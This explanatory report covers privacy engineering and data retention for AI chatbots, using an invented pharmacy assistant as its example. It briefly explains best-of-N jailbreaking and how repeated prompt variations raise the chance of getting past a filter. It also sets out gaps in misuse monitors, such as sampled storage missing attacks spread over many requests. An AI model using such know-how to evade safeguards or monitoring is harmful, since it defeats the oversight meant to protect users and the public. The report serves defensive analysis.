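Guidance specific to chatbots is mostly unofficial or recent. Barberá's 2025 report is on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) website, but its views are hers and not necessarily the Board's. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has drafted guidelines on language model systems. Its *Abridged Report* (2026) invited comments on the draft by 25 June, and PPC Land's *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* describes a path to adoption in November.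 Barberá is one of the draft's experts, so agreement between the two documents is not independent confirmation.

### Asking for less

The easiest way to protect personal data is not to collect it. The pharmacy can ask "How old are you?" instead of requesting a date of birth, and it can let customers use the assistant without logging in. If a customer logs in, the product can work out the few facts that matter and send only those to the model. In this invented example, the left column shows what the pharmacy holds or the customer types.

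| Data | Does the dose depend on it? | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Mary Walsh | No | Nothing |
| Born 14 March 1961 | Possibly on her age | Age 65 |
| Decompensated cirrhosis | Yes | The diagnosis |
| Weighs 62kg | Only if she is under 50kg | "Over 50kg" |
| A year of orders | Only on other medicines that contain paracetamol | "No other paracetamol ordered" |
| Home address | No | Nothing |

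The row on orders shows why the rule also requires adequate data. If she were already taking a cold remedy that contains paracetamol, an assistant without that fact could give her a dangerous answer. The model still doesn't need data on her other purchases.

CIPL's test for necessity is how removing data affects the results. The pharmacy could put a few hundred typical questions to the assistant with and without each field, and have a pharmacist compare the answers. If removing a field never changes the advice, the pharmacy would struggle to call that field necessary.

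### How a detector finds personal data

Customers also type details that nobody asked for, so the product has to find personal data in ordinary text. The simplest detectors look for patterns. An email address contains an @ sign followed by a domain, and a payment card number has a check digit that a program can verify. Pattern matching is fast and predictable but doesn't work well for names, since "Rose" can be a person's name or a flower. OpenAI notes that tools based on fixed rules often miss subtler personal information.

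A token classifier instead labels each token according to the text around it. In April 2026, OpenAI released one called Privacy Filter, which is free to download and adapt. It has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million of them at a time, so it can run on a laptop or in a web browser. A product can therefore mask personal data in a message before the message leaves the customer's device. The filter covers eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords.

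In the filter's model card, a document describing how the model works and performs, OpenAI (2026) explains the process:

1. OpenAI first trained a model to predict the next token, as for a chatbot. It then replaced the part that outputs words with one that outputs labels, and let each token draw on the 128 tokens on either side of it.
2. For each token, the model scores 33 possible labels. One means ordinary text. The other 32 are four labels for each category, which mark the beginning, middle or end of an item, or an item that is a single token long.
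3. A decoder chooses the best sequence of labels for the whole text, and the product masks the items that those labels mark.

Leaving out small terms for the start and end of the text, the decoder looks for the sequence of labels y that maximises

score(y) = Σ s(t, y(t)) + Σ b(y(t−1), y(t))

Here s(t, y(t)) is the model's score for a label at token t, and b is a bonus or penalty for moving from one label to the next. The decoder compares complete sequences of labels and rules out impossible ones. Suppose that, scored separately, the best label for "Ben" is "beginning of a name" and the best for "Morgan" is "single-token name". The second label can't follow the first, so the decoder will probably choose "beginning" and "end" instead, which masks "Ben Morgan" as one name.

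Developers can change b to make the filter start and continue items more readily, which masks more text and catches more personal data. Changing the categories requires retraining the model, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy that developers can edit.

### What Privacy Filter catches and misses

On PII-Masking-300k, a large artificial benchmark in six European languages, the filter had a recall of 98.0% and a precision of 94.0%. OpenAI then found that some personal data in the benchmark was unlabelled. After excluding those cases, OpenAI measured a recall of 98.1% and a precision of 96.8%.

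Because the corrections started from items the filter had flagged, they could remove false alarms but couldn't reveal personal data that both the benchmark and the filter had missed. The true recall may therefore be somewhat lower.

These figures also count tokens instead of whole identifiers. A filter that masks most of a phone number but leaves the last two digits scores well per token. OpenAI's results by language are probably a better guide, because their average F1 score matches the one OpenAI reports for whole identifiers. Recall in these results ranges from 93.7% in Dutch to 96.9% in French.

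The filter did much worse on SPY, an artificial set of medical consultations and legal questions, with 79.5% recall and 41.4% precision. The precision figure partly understates the filter's performance, because SPY labels only the personal data of the person asking. Masking the name of a customer's mother counts as an error, although a pharmacy might want it masked. Retraining on 10% of SPY's training examples raised both figures to about 96%. This is encouraging for deployers with good examples of their own, but some of the gain comes from learning SPY's particular labelling rules. The comparison also left out dates, so it doesn't show how well the filter handles dates of birth in medical text.

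Dates are a weakness elsewhere. OpenAI tested short English examples in which a clue such as "my home landline number" came before or after the personal data, or was missing.

| Share of personal data found | No clue | Clue before | Clue after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 88.5% | 99.4% | 95.5% |
| Email addresses | 96.2% | 100% | 97.4% |
| Phone numbers | 31.8% | 91.9% | 57.4% |
| Dates | 22.0% | 89.4% | 49.6% |
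| Addresses | 21.4% | 41.4% | 36.8% |
| All eight categories | 58.4% | 86.3% | 70.5% |

It is often reasonable for the filter to miss a bare date, since most dates aren't private. But chatbot users often send private dates without any context in the same message. If the assistant asks for a date of birth and the customer types only "14/03/1961", the clue is in the assistant's question, so the product should give the filter both messages together. The low figure for addresses is harder to excuse, because the filter missed more than half of them even when the clue came first.

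The model can also miss personal data when the clue that identifies it appears much earlier in the text. In another test, the user said that a code word such as "marigold" would stand for an account number, then gave the number much later. Recall fell as the gap grew. OpenAI suspects that the training data contained too few such cases. The model's design probably matters too, because information can move at most 128 tokens in each of its eight layers, or about 1,000 tokens in total.

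Results were also worse in languages outside the main benchmark. With the clue first, OpenAI reports 95.6% recall for English, although the breakdown by category gives 86.3% for what appears to be the same test. Recall in the other 11 languages ranged from 71.5% for Turkish to 82.1% for Korean. In a separate set of longer examples, Portuguese reached 93.1% and Hausa 80.1%. A pharmacy with many Turkish-speaking customers would need to test the filter on Turkish messages rather than rely on the headline score.

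Unusual formatting causes further misses. Recall was 63.1% when extra spaces broke up the data, and 67.4% when digits appeared as words, as in "two six eight". People may write this way to evade a filter, but a phone call transcript can look the same. Letters spelled out as "charlie, oscar, lima" also caused false alarms, because several of those words are also names, and precision fell to 27.3%. When the text misdescribed the data, for example by calling an email address the title of a painting, recall was 68.7%.

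### The chance that one identifier gets through

Even a good detector often leaves something behind in a long text. If it catches each identifier with probability r, and the misses are independent, then for a text with n identifiers

probability that at least one remains = 1 − r^n

With 97% recall and ten identifiers, this is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%.

| Recall per identifier | 3 identifiers | 10 identifiers | 30 identifiers |
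|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3% | 10% | 26% |
| 97% | 9% | 26% | 60% |
| 90% | 27% | 65% | 96% |
| 80% | 49% | 89% | Over 99% |

To clean 95% of texts with ten identifiers completely, the detector would need a recall of about 99.5%.

Missed identifiers probably cluster, as unsupported statements do. If a letter contains the same unusual surname ten times, a detector that misses it once may well miss it every time. If the detector always misses either all ten copies or none, the chance that any remain is only 3%, but then all ten remain. Whether or not misses cluster, the average is 0.3 missed identifiers per text, or about 300 in every 1,000 such texts.

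Repetition can also help, because once the detector has found a name anywhere in a conversation, an ordinary text search can mask every other copy. A short question to the medicines assistant may contain only a name and a date of birth, so it carries much less risk than a hospital letter that the customer uploads. The pharmacy could reasonably accept typed questions and refuse uploads.

### Replacing names and putting them back

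Replacing names with identical labels can make it unclear which person a message refers to. In OpenAI's example of Privacy Filter, the filter replaces both Jordan, who receives an email, and Maya Chen, who sends it, with the same label for a private person. If a customer asked about doses for two named relatives, one weighing 44kg and the other with cirrhosis, identical labels could lead the assistant to give one of them the other's dose.

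Numbered placeholders solve most of this:

1. The product replaces "Mary Walsh" with PERSON_1 and "Joan Walsh" with PERSON_2, and stores the pairs in a table on its own servers.
2. It uses the same placeholder each time the same name comes up in the conversation.
3. The provider's model receives only the placeholders and uses them in its answer.
4. The product swaps the real names back in before it displays the answer.

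The developer still has to link different forms of a name, because a detector finds "Mary Walsh" and "Mrs Walsh" but doesn't establish that they are the same person. The model may also change "PERSON_1" to "Person 1", so that the real name isn't swapped back in and the customer sees the placeholder. A simple check for leftover placeholders catches most of these cases. The table of names is itself personal data, so the product should delete it when the conversation ends.

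Placeholders reduce what the provider receives, but they don't usually take the text outside data protection law. The EDPB's *Anonymisation / pseudonymisation* distinguishes anonymisation, which breaks the link to a person completely, from pseudonymisation, which only weakens it. The pharmacy's table preserves that link, so the text isn't anonymised.

If the provider only processes the text on the pharmacy's behalf, the text is personal data for the provider too, even though the provider has no table. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, but in this case the pharmacy's ability to identify the customer counts for both of them. The EDPB gives the example of a shop that sends customer records to an agency for analysis. The shop can identify its customers, so the records are personal data for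 the agency too.

The outcome could differ for a research institute that receives hospital records without names and decides independently how to use them, because the EDPB would judge whether the institute itself could identify the patients. The EDPB's guidelines are still a draft, and the consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

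### Identification without a name

A message can identify someone even after the detector has found every name, date and address, because a few ordinary facts together may fit only one person. Privacy Filter has no category for diagnoses, jobs or family circumstances, and OpenAI trained it to keep context that isn't strongly tied to a person. The medicines assistant needs some of that context.

Suppose the pharmacy serves a town of 100,000 adults, one in 2,000 of whom has decompensated cirrhosis. That is 50 people. If half are women, and one in 60 is 65 years old, the expected number of other people who match the customer is

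100,000 × 1/2,000 × 1/2 × 1/60 ≈ 0.4

The chance that nobody else in the town matches her is then about two in three. If the product sends "aged 60 to 69" instead of "aged 65", the expected number of other matches rises to about four, and the chance that nobody else matches falls below 2%. These proportions are invented, and the calculation assumes that age, sex and diagnosis are unrelated, but the example shows why an age band can protect someone much better than an exact age, usually without changing the advice.

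She is the only match, but a stranger might not be able to find her without a list of local people with cirrhosis. A neighbour or a hospital employee might recognise her immediately. The result of the EDPB's test therefore depends on which means of identification somebody is reasonably likely to use. Its draft has three criteria for anonymous data, which broadly concern isolating one person's record, linking it to other information, and inferring more from it. Data that passes all three is safely anonymous, while data that fails any of them needs further analysis.

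Language models make linking and inference easier. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) cite an experiment by Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), as evidence that models can identify people online on a large scale from indirect information. Automation makes it practical to piece together such clues for thousands of people, which a patient investigator could always do by hand for one.

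The same draft describes a 2024 study in which Park and colleagues built AI simulations of real people, which reproduced their behaviour with up to 80% accuracy after two hours of interviews and 60% from basic demographic information alone. The study shows how much a model can infer from facts that look harmless, although it measured prediction rather than identification. If a customer of the pharmacy mentioned her medicines but not her diagnosis, a model might still infer that she has liver disease.

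A name detector can't prevent this. The product can generalise details, as with the age band, or drop the ones that don't affect the answer. It can't remove the diagnosis, so some risk remains, and the pharmacy has to manage that risk by limiting who receives the text.

### What redaction costs the answer

Masking too much can make an answer worse or impossible. In OpenAI's example email, the filter masks the date of a product launch along with the personal details. A model given the masked version couldn't be used to find the launch date.

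For the medicines assistant, the filter's date category covers dates of birth and even birth years. If redaction runs first, the model doesn't receive the customer's age, so the product has to calculate it beforehand. A customer may also write that she took four tablets yesterday evening and ask when she can have more. If the filter masks the time as a private date, the assistant can't work out whether 24 hours have passed. The filter could also mistake a disease named after a person for personal data. If it took the name in Wilson's disease, which damages the liver, for somebody's surname, it would remove the most important word in the message.

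OpenAI warns that both kinds of error can be harmful in medical and legal work, since a miss exposes personal data and excess masking removes context that people need. Its tests measure only how well the filter finds personal data, so high precision doesn't guarantee good answers. One wrongly masked diagnosis can do more harm than 50 wrongly masked street names, although each error counts equally towards precision. The pharmacy should compare the assistant's answers with and without redaction, and have a pharmacist grade them. If masking removes a diagnosis, dose, weight or time, the pharmacy could exempt those details or have the assistant ask for them again.

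### Limits on retrieval

Redacting a question achieves little if the product then adds the customer's whole file to the prompt. According to the Council of Europe's draft, retrieval, plugins and memory functions all increase the risk of unauthorised access and of personal data leaking from one context into another.

The product needs to enforce permissions for restricted documents outside the model. Each document in the search index carries a list of the users or groups who may read it. When a user asks a question, the product identifies them by their login, not by anything they type, and searches only the documents they may read. The model can't reveal other records because it never receives them. Telling the model "do not reveal other customers' records" is much weaker, because a user may be able to get the model to ignore that instruction.

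Checking permissions before the search is also better than checking afterwards. If the product searches everything, keeps the five best results and then removes four that belong to other customers, the model has only one document to answer from, whereas a search limited to permitted documents could have returned five. The index also has to keep up with permission changes, or an employee who has moved to another branch could still retrieve the old branch's records.

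A user's permission to see a record doesn't mean the model needs it. Mary Walsh is allowed to see her entire order history, but the model doesn't need all of it to answer her question. This matters more for agents because, as CIPL points out, they often decide for themselves what data to process. Instead of giving the agent access to her account, the pharmacy can give it a tool that answers one question, such as whether she has ordered anything containing paracetamol in the past month. The agent then can't collect more than the tool returns, however it interprets its task.

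The medicines assistant mostly avoids these problems because it answers from public pages. If the pharmacy adds customer records, it should keep them in a separate index that the assistant doesn't search for general questions about medicines.

### Limits on memory

Some assistants save facts from one conversation and add them to the prompt in later ones. This spares the customer from repeating her diagnosis, but something she mentioned once can then enter every future prompt, whether or not it is relevant to the question. The emerging risks listed in the Council of Europe's draft include assistants that continuously collect and analyse people's habits, preferences and routines.

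Memory can also make advice less safe. Suppose a family shares one pharmacy account. The assistant records that "the customer" weighs 62kg, and a month later that customer's 44kg mother uses the account to ask about paracetamol. The assistant may use the wrong weight without asking. The data was accurate and necessary when the pharmacy collected it, but it became dangerous when the product applied it to someone else.

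A sensible product therefore saves nothing by default, or only a short list of approved facts, such as a preferred language or local branch. It keeps each customer's memory separate, shows customers what it has saved, and lets them delete it. Health details could expire at the end of the conversation. The medicines assistant would then have to ask about weight and liver disease every time, which is a minor nuisance but lets the customer report a change.

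### Scanning the answer

The answer needs its own check because personal data can enter it from a retrieved document, from memory or from the model's training. It may also contain a made-up claim about a real person, which can count as personal data too. The product can run the same kind of detector on the answer as on the question, but it has to apply a different rule. A reply to a customer can usually include her own name but not another customer's. It should also keep the branch's phone number, although that looks just like a private one.

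Detectors only partly separate public information from private. Privacy Filter is meant to leave public information alone, and OpenAI has trained an internal version with separate labels for public and private items, so it can tell a home address from an official state residence. A pharmacy can use a simpler method, which is to keep a list of its branches' addresses and phone numbers and allow only those through.

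The product can also run an ordinary text search on the answer, looking for the names and numbers it removed from the question and for values from the other records it retrieved. This finds every exact copy, which no classifier guarantees, but it misses paraphrases such as "the patient from Elm Street with cirrhosis".

Privacy Filter uses the words on both sides of an item, but if the product displays the answer while the model is still generating it, the words after the item don't exist yet. If the clue to a phone number comes after it, the filter then has roughly the same information as in the tests with no clue, where it found 31.8% of phone numbers instead of 57.4%. Holding back each sentence until it is complete restores most of that context, and the delay would hardly be noticeable for short answers about medicines.

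## What is stored after the answer, and the conflict with misuse monitoring

After the medicines assistant has answered Mary Walsh, the pharmacy and the model's provider may each keep a copy of what she typed. Redaction can remove her name from those copies but not her diagnosis, because the model needed it to answer. Data minimisation and the related rule limiting how long data is stored favour deleting the copies quickly. People who look for misuse want to keep them, because some attacks can be detected only by comparing many requests.

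### Four records with different lifetimes

A provider rarely has a single retention period, because it keeps different records for different reasons. An abuse-monitoring log holds prompts, answers and classifier results so that the provider can detect misuse. Some features also need stored data, such as an uploaded file or a saved conversation, which OpenAI calls "application state". When an automated check flags a conversation as a possible breach of the rules, the provider may keep it for longer. The provider may also keep the classifier's scores after deleting the text they describe.

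| Record | OpenAI's service for developers | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse-monitoring log | Up to 30 days by default | At least 30 days for its most capable models |
| Data a feature needs | From about ten minutes to indefinitely | Uploaded files until the customer deletes them |
| Flagged content | No fixed limit if OpenAI needs it to prevent harm | Up to two years |
| Classifier scores | Part of the abuse-monitoring log | Up to seven years on consumer plans |

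OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or anyone else from harm.

How long OpenAI keeps application state depends on the feature. Responses from background jobs stay on disk for roughly ten minutes, and audio answers are kept for an hour. One of the main interfaces for generating answers stores them for at least 30 days unless the developer switches this off. Saved conversations, files and hosted search indexes remain until the customer deletes them. This would hardly matter if the pharmacy put only the NHS page in such an index, but customer records could stay there for years if nobody remembered to remove them. OpenAI's moderation service stores nothing, so a deployer can add that filter without creating another record.

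On consumer plans, Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years and their harm scores for up to seven. A score reveals less than the text, which is a reason to accept a longer period, but it is still personal data when it is attached to an account. A parent's question about paracetamol poisoning could easily get a high score for self-harm, and that score could be kept five years longer than the conversation.

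The amount of data that a thief could take, or a court could demand, grows in proportion to the retention period:

records held at any time = new records per day × days kept

If the medicines assistant has 2,000 conversations a day, a 30-day log holds 60,000 conversations. If the provider flags 1% and keeps those for two years, it also holds about 14,600 flagged conversations. These would include many of the most private conversations, since questions about overdoses are among the most likely to trigger a flag.

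### What zero data retention promises

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a provider's commitment not to store approved business customers' prompts and answers after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds that the company's staff can't review the content, and that the company doesn't train on business data unless the customer agrees. Developers have to apply for ZDR, and it has never covered people who use ChatGPT on a free or personal paid plan.

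OpenAI's zero data retention (ZDR) commitment has exceptions. OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report, and keeps any flagged image for manual review. Features that need storage may still store data for ZDR customers. Tools run by other companies are subject to those companies' rules. ZDR keeps customer content out of the abuse-monitoring log, but not the metadata OpenAI derives from that content, such as classifier outputs.

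Anthropic has similar exceptions. Its ZDR agreements don't cover beta products unless the customer negotiates coverage, and uploaded files stay until the customer deletes them. If a developer asks for answers in a fixed data format, Anthropic may cache some data for up to 24 hours.

OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR from a customer for a specific model, after written notice. Under Private Retention, it then stores the content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and doesn't let people read it unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, which OpenAI reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, it may keep content its classifiers flag and have staff read it. A buyer who signs up for ZDR on today's model therefore can't assume it will apply to the next one.

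*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article from the American consultancy Convective, points out that OpenAI's promise about access applies to its personnel. Automated safety systems still process everything, which is unavoidable if the provider is to run any harm filter. A customer who takes "zero" to mean that no person or system examines the data has misunderstood the contract.

ZDR also applies only to the provider, so the pharmacy's own website may still log the name, date of birth and diagnosis, and keep them for as long as the pharmacy likes. For a small deployer, that log is probably the bigger risk.

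### Misuse spread over many requests

A filter that checks one exchange at a time can miss an attack whose parts all look ordinary. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. A security consultant might have good reasons to ask all of this, but the questions together deserve more attention than any one alone.

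Repetition is another problem. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. If a filter stops 99.5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%. The true figure would probably be lower because similar prompts tend to fail together, but repeated attempts clearly improve the attacker's chances.

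The same attack leaves nearly 500 refusals on one account. At the 0.05% false-block rate that Anthropic measured for its weapons filter, an ordinary user who sent 500 messages would average 0.25 refusals. The provider could tell these two users apart by counting refusals. It would need to store only the account number, the time and whether the filter blocked the message, not the messages themselves.

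Counting refusals is unreliable because an attacker can use many accounts and some legitimate users are falsely blocked far more often than others. A biology teacher using Fable 5 in its first week, for example, could have collected dozens of refusals in an afternoon. Counting also fails completely on Houze's example, where the filter may not have refused anything. To connect the questions in that example, the monitoring system needs the text, or at least a summary of what each conversation was about. There are therefore good reasons to keep history, but the amount needed depends on the attack, and only some attacks justify keeping everybody's text.

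According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, some of the attempted misuse the company has found involved credentials stolen from business customers. Because the login is genuine in these cases, the provider has to look for a change in how the account is used, which it can't recognise without some record of normal use.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule and the objections to it

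On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) on its strongest models. It released Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners and Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model with more safeguards, to everyone else. Businesses using either model, including through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, had to let Anthropic keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. The terms for older Claude models stayed the same. Consumer plans didn't change, because Anthropic already stored those conversations.

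By default, Anthropic's staff could not open stored conversations. If an automated system flagged one, a small group of approved reviewers could read it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days, except for flagged data and anything the law required it to keep.

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on these terms, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains a reasoning test for AI models, refused to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because the tests would have exposed its private questions.

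CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models, and attributes this to privacy frameworks and the GDPR. This oversimplifies the law, because the GDPR doesn't forbid a 30-day log that a company can show to be necessary, and security is a recognised purpose. Contracts and professional secrecy were probably harder obstacles. Anthropic's customers told it that adding another company that holds their data means notifying all their own customers and updating contracts, and some rules tightly restrict who may see privileged legal material or drug safety reports.

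In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. It still called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Anthropic's willingness to risk losing business is some evidence that it believes in the rule, but it doesn't show how many attacks the rule stops.

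OpenAI took the opportunity to preview Private Safety Processing on 19 August. The system finds patterns across requests, and OpenAI presented it as a way to keep offering ZDR. Anthropic changed course on 1 September. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reported that the company announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers hold the monitoring data themselves. Until that system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with ZDR.

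According to Convective, OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing to developers in phases on 22 September. OpenAI now lists it among its data controls, with a technical whitepaper and a setup guide. Anthropic is rolling out its system in phases to customers who apply through its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* page, though applying doesn't guarantee access.

The 30-day rule remains the default, and in November Anthropic extended it to Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes the temporary ZDR option as being for eligible customers' "own internal business applications". A medicines assistant on a public website doesn't appear to be an internal application, although Anthropic has agreed terms under which some products can pass the option on to their business customers. The pharmacy could accept the 30 days or apply for the new system, but it would probably do better to use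 an older Claude model, which still qualifies for ordinary ZDR, because answering questions about paracetamol from an NHS page doesn't require the most capable model on the market.

### How OpenAI's Private Safety Processing works

Convective's summary of the setup guide, together with OpenAI's own announcement, gives the following sequence for a ZDR customer:

1. OpenAI's existing classifiers check each exchange as it happens.
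2. If a classifier refers an exchange for further checking, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own Amazon or Microsoft storage.
3. The record expires after 30 days. The customer must not set its storage to delete records sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy.
4. Automated software examines related records together and looks for patterns of misuse.
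5. If it finds one, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate it in its own systems.
6. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. A customer that wants to appeal can choose to share the content.

When customer-managed encryption is on, OpenAI can't decrypt a record with its key alone. OpenAI also announced a version that stores the data on OpenAI's servers under keys the customer controls. Convective treats these as different kinds of trust, because the provider holds the data only in the second version, where it still can't read it without the customer's keys.

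The phrase "zero data retention" is somewhat misleading here, because a pharmacy that adopts the system may have up to 30 days of encrypted health questions in its own storage that it didn't have before. It has to cover them in its privacy notice and restrict who can open them. It also has to decide how to respond if a customer asks it to erase her data on day three, when OpenAI's rules require it to keep the record until day 30.

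Storing only a selection of requests is good for privacy, but it can miss attacks that are spread over several requests. Suppose an attack consists of 20 harmless-looking requests, and each has a 10% chance of being stored, whether by referral or by sampling. On average, two of them will be stored. The chance that at least two are stored is about 61%, so the system has a fair chance of catching a pattern that is recognisable from two requests. The chance that at least five are stored is only about 4%, so it will nearly always miss a pattern that takes five to recognise. The 10% rate is invented, and a good classifier would refer suspicious requests much more often than innocent ones, but Houze's example is difficult because its parts don't look suspicious.

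### How Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards differs

Anthropic's system analyses a rolling window of traffic, which suggests that it uses a fuller record than OpenAI's selection. It looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. The customer can keep the activity data in its own Amazon, Microsoft or Google storage, under its own encryption keys. Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options that a business has to enable individually. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing and moving the data.

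Alerts go directly to the customer, and Anthropic doesn't require review by its own staff. Wells Fargo, one of the banks consulted, said it keeps custody of its data while Anthropic runs the detection.

| | Anthropic's default rule | OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is in the store | All prompts and answers | Exchanges that a classifier refers or a sampling rule selects | A rolling window of activity |
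| Where it is | With Anthropic or the cloud platform | In the customer's cloud storage | In the customer's cloud storage, if it chooses this |
| Who holds the keys | The provider, with customer keys as an option | The customer, whose key OpenAI needs to decrypt a record | The customer, if it chooses this |
| How long it lasts | At least 30 days, longer for flagged content | 30 days | Reports differ |
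| What the provider's staff can see | Flagged conversations | The alert's category and severity | No content, if the customer chooses fully automated review |
| Who reviews alerts | Approved Anthropic staff | The customer, while OpenAI decides on enforcement | The customer |

Reports conflict on how long the data must be kept. According to DeepLearning.AI's comparison, the 30-day requirement still applies on the customer's servers, whereas The Stack reports that customers store the data under their own retention policies. This difference affects misuse detection, because a customer that could choose to keep data for only one day would escape most of the monitoring.

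A more important uncertainty is what Anthropic learns from an alert. OpenAI has stated that it receives a category and a severity and can enforce its rules on that basis. Anthropic's announcement explains what the customer receives but is vague about what Anthropic receives. If the alert went only to the customer, the system would work well against a thief using a bank's stolen login, because the bank would want to stop him. It would do little against a business owner who was the attacker, because he would be reviewing the alerts about himself.

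Even an honest customer needs someone to read the alerts, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* observes that a regulated firm now has to staff the alert queue. A large bank already has a team for this, but a pharmacy chain may have one IT manager, who would have to judge whether a series of questions about toxic doses came from a poisoner, a nursing student or a frightened parent.

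### Software that reads what staff cannot

Both companies' promises are about access by people. Software written by the provider still has to decrypt the records at some point to find patterns in them. This is the main criticism in DeepLearning.AI's article, which also says that neither company had explained how its software would read data that its staff couldn't. The article appeared in early September, before OpenAI's whitepaper, so the second criticism is partly out of date for OpenAI. The main criticism still holds, because a customer who controls the key must at some stage let the provider's program use it.

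Technical measures can narrow this gap. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali discusses confidential computing, which processes data inside a protected area of a chip that the machine's operator can't inspect. Remote attestation gives the customer cryptographic evidence of which program is running there. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such infrastructure, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because the provider will want to change its detectors whenever attackers change their methods, and the customer then has to check each new version.

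Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, takes a similar view in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He considers OpenAI's architecture entirely feasible but expects verification to be hard, and he notes that no system can detect behaviour over time without remembering something. He says Anthropic wants enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. That contrast was accurate in August, but Enterprise Frontier Safeguards has since brought Anthropic much closer to OpenAI's position.

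### Clearing false alarms

Stored text also helps to clear users who were wrongly flagged, which is another reason to retain it. Most flags are false because attackers are rare. If attackers use 20 of 100,000 business accounts, a monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other accounts will flag 18 attackers and about 500 innocent businesses.

A reviewer who can read the conversations may clear most of the 500 quickly, because penetration testers tend to mention their contracts and clients. A provider that sees only the label "cyber, high severity" can suspend all 518 accounts, ignore them all or write to the customers. Writing to them is reasonable, but it takes time, and guilty customers will also reply that nothing is wrong. Giving the provider less data can therefore lead to harsher treatment of people the monitor wrongly flags. An innocent customer can clear itself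 by sharing its content, so OpenAI's appeal route is important even though it comes at the end of the process.

The provider could monitor for misuse by keeping only the conversations that triggered an alert, roughly as OpenAI's system does, instead of keeping everyone's text for 30 days. A log of all conversations is useful mainly for finding patterns that classifiers missed at the time, including patterns of attacks that the company learned about later.

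### Breaches, staff and courts

Somebody may steal, misuse or demand any data a company stores. Anthropic's access log deals with curious employees fairly well, since reviewers who know the system records each access are less likely to browse, but it does less about outside attackers. Moving the records to customers' storage removes one very attractive target and creates many smaller ones, some with weaker defences. That is probably an improvement for Wells Fargo, but it may not be for the pharmacy, because Anthropic's security team is likely to be better than the pharmacy's.

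Courts can override a deletion schedule. In May 2025, in the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including chats that users had erased. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended that September. The court later ordered it to give the news publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Removing those details doesn't always prevent someone from recognising the person, as with Mary Walsh's diagnosis.

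The order shows that a company will delete data after 30 days only if nobody stops it. When deletion stops, the store grows by a day's traffic every day. If an order like this one had covered the medicines assistant's logs, they would have grown from 60,000 conversations to about 330,000 over four and a half months, even though none of those customers had anything to do with a newspaper's copyright.

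OpenAI said that ZDR customers were unaffected because it had never had their data. This is the best practical argument for ZDR, stronger than any promise about encryption or staff access. It applies less clearly to the new designs, which store the data on the customer's servers. According to DeepLearning.AI's comparison, neither company had addressed whether a court could obtain that data in a lawsuit against the AI company. If the customer were sued, a court could presumably order it to produce the data. Under ordinary ZDR, a pharmacy that kept no logs of its own would have had nothing to produce.

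### What nobody outside has measured

The dispute depends on how much misuse can be detected from the stored history, and there are no independent figures for that. Anthropic reports substantial evidence of attempted misuse, including sophisticated cyberattacks, but doesn't say how many cases it found only by comparing requests over time. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether keeping 30 days of history catches far more misuse than keeping seven would, or how many attacks a full log would reveal that OpenAI's selective store misses. The false-alarm rates of both monitors are also unknown, as is the share of alerts that customers investigate.

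When DeepLearning.AI compared the designs in early September, neither company had published an independent audit. Experts can look for flaws in a design by reading a whitepaper, but somebody still has to confirm that the running system matches the design.

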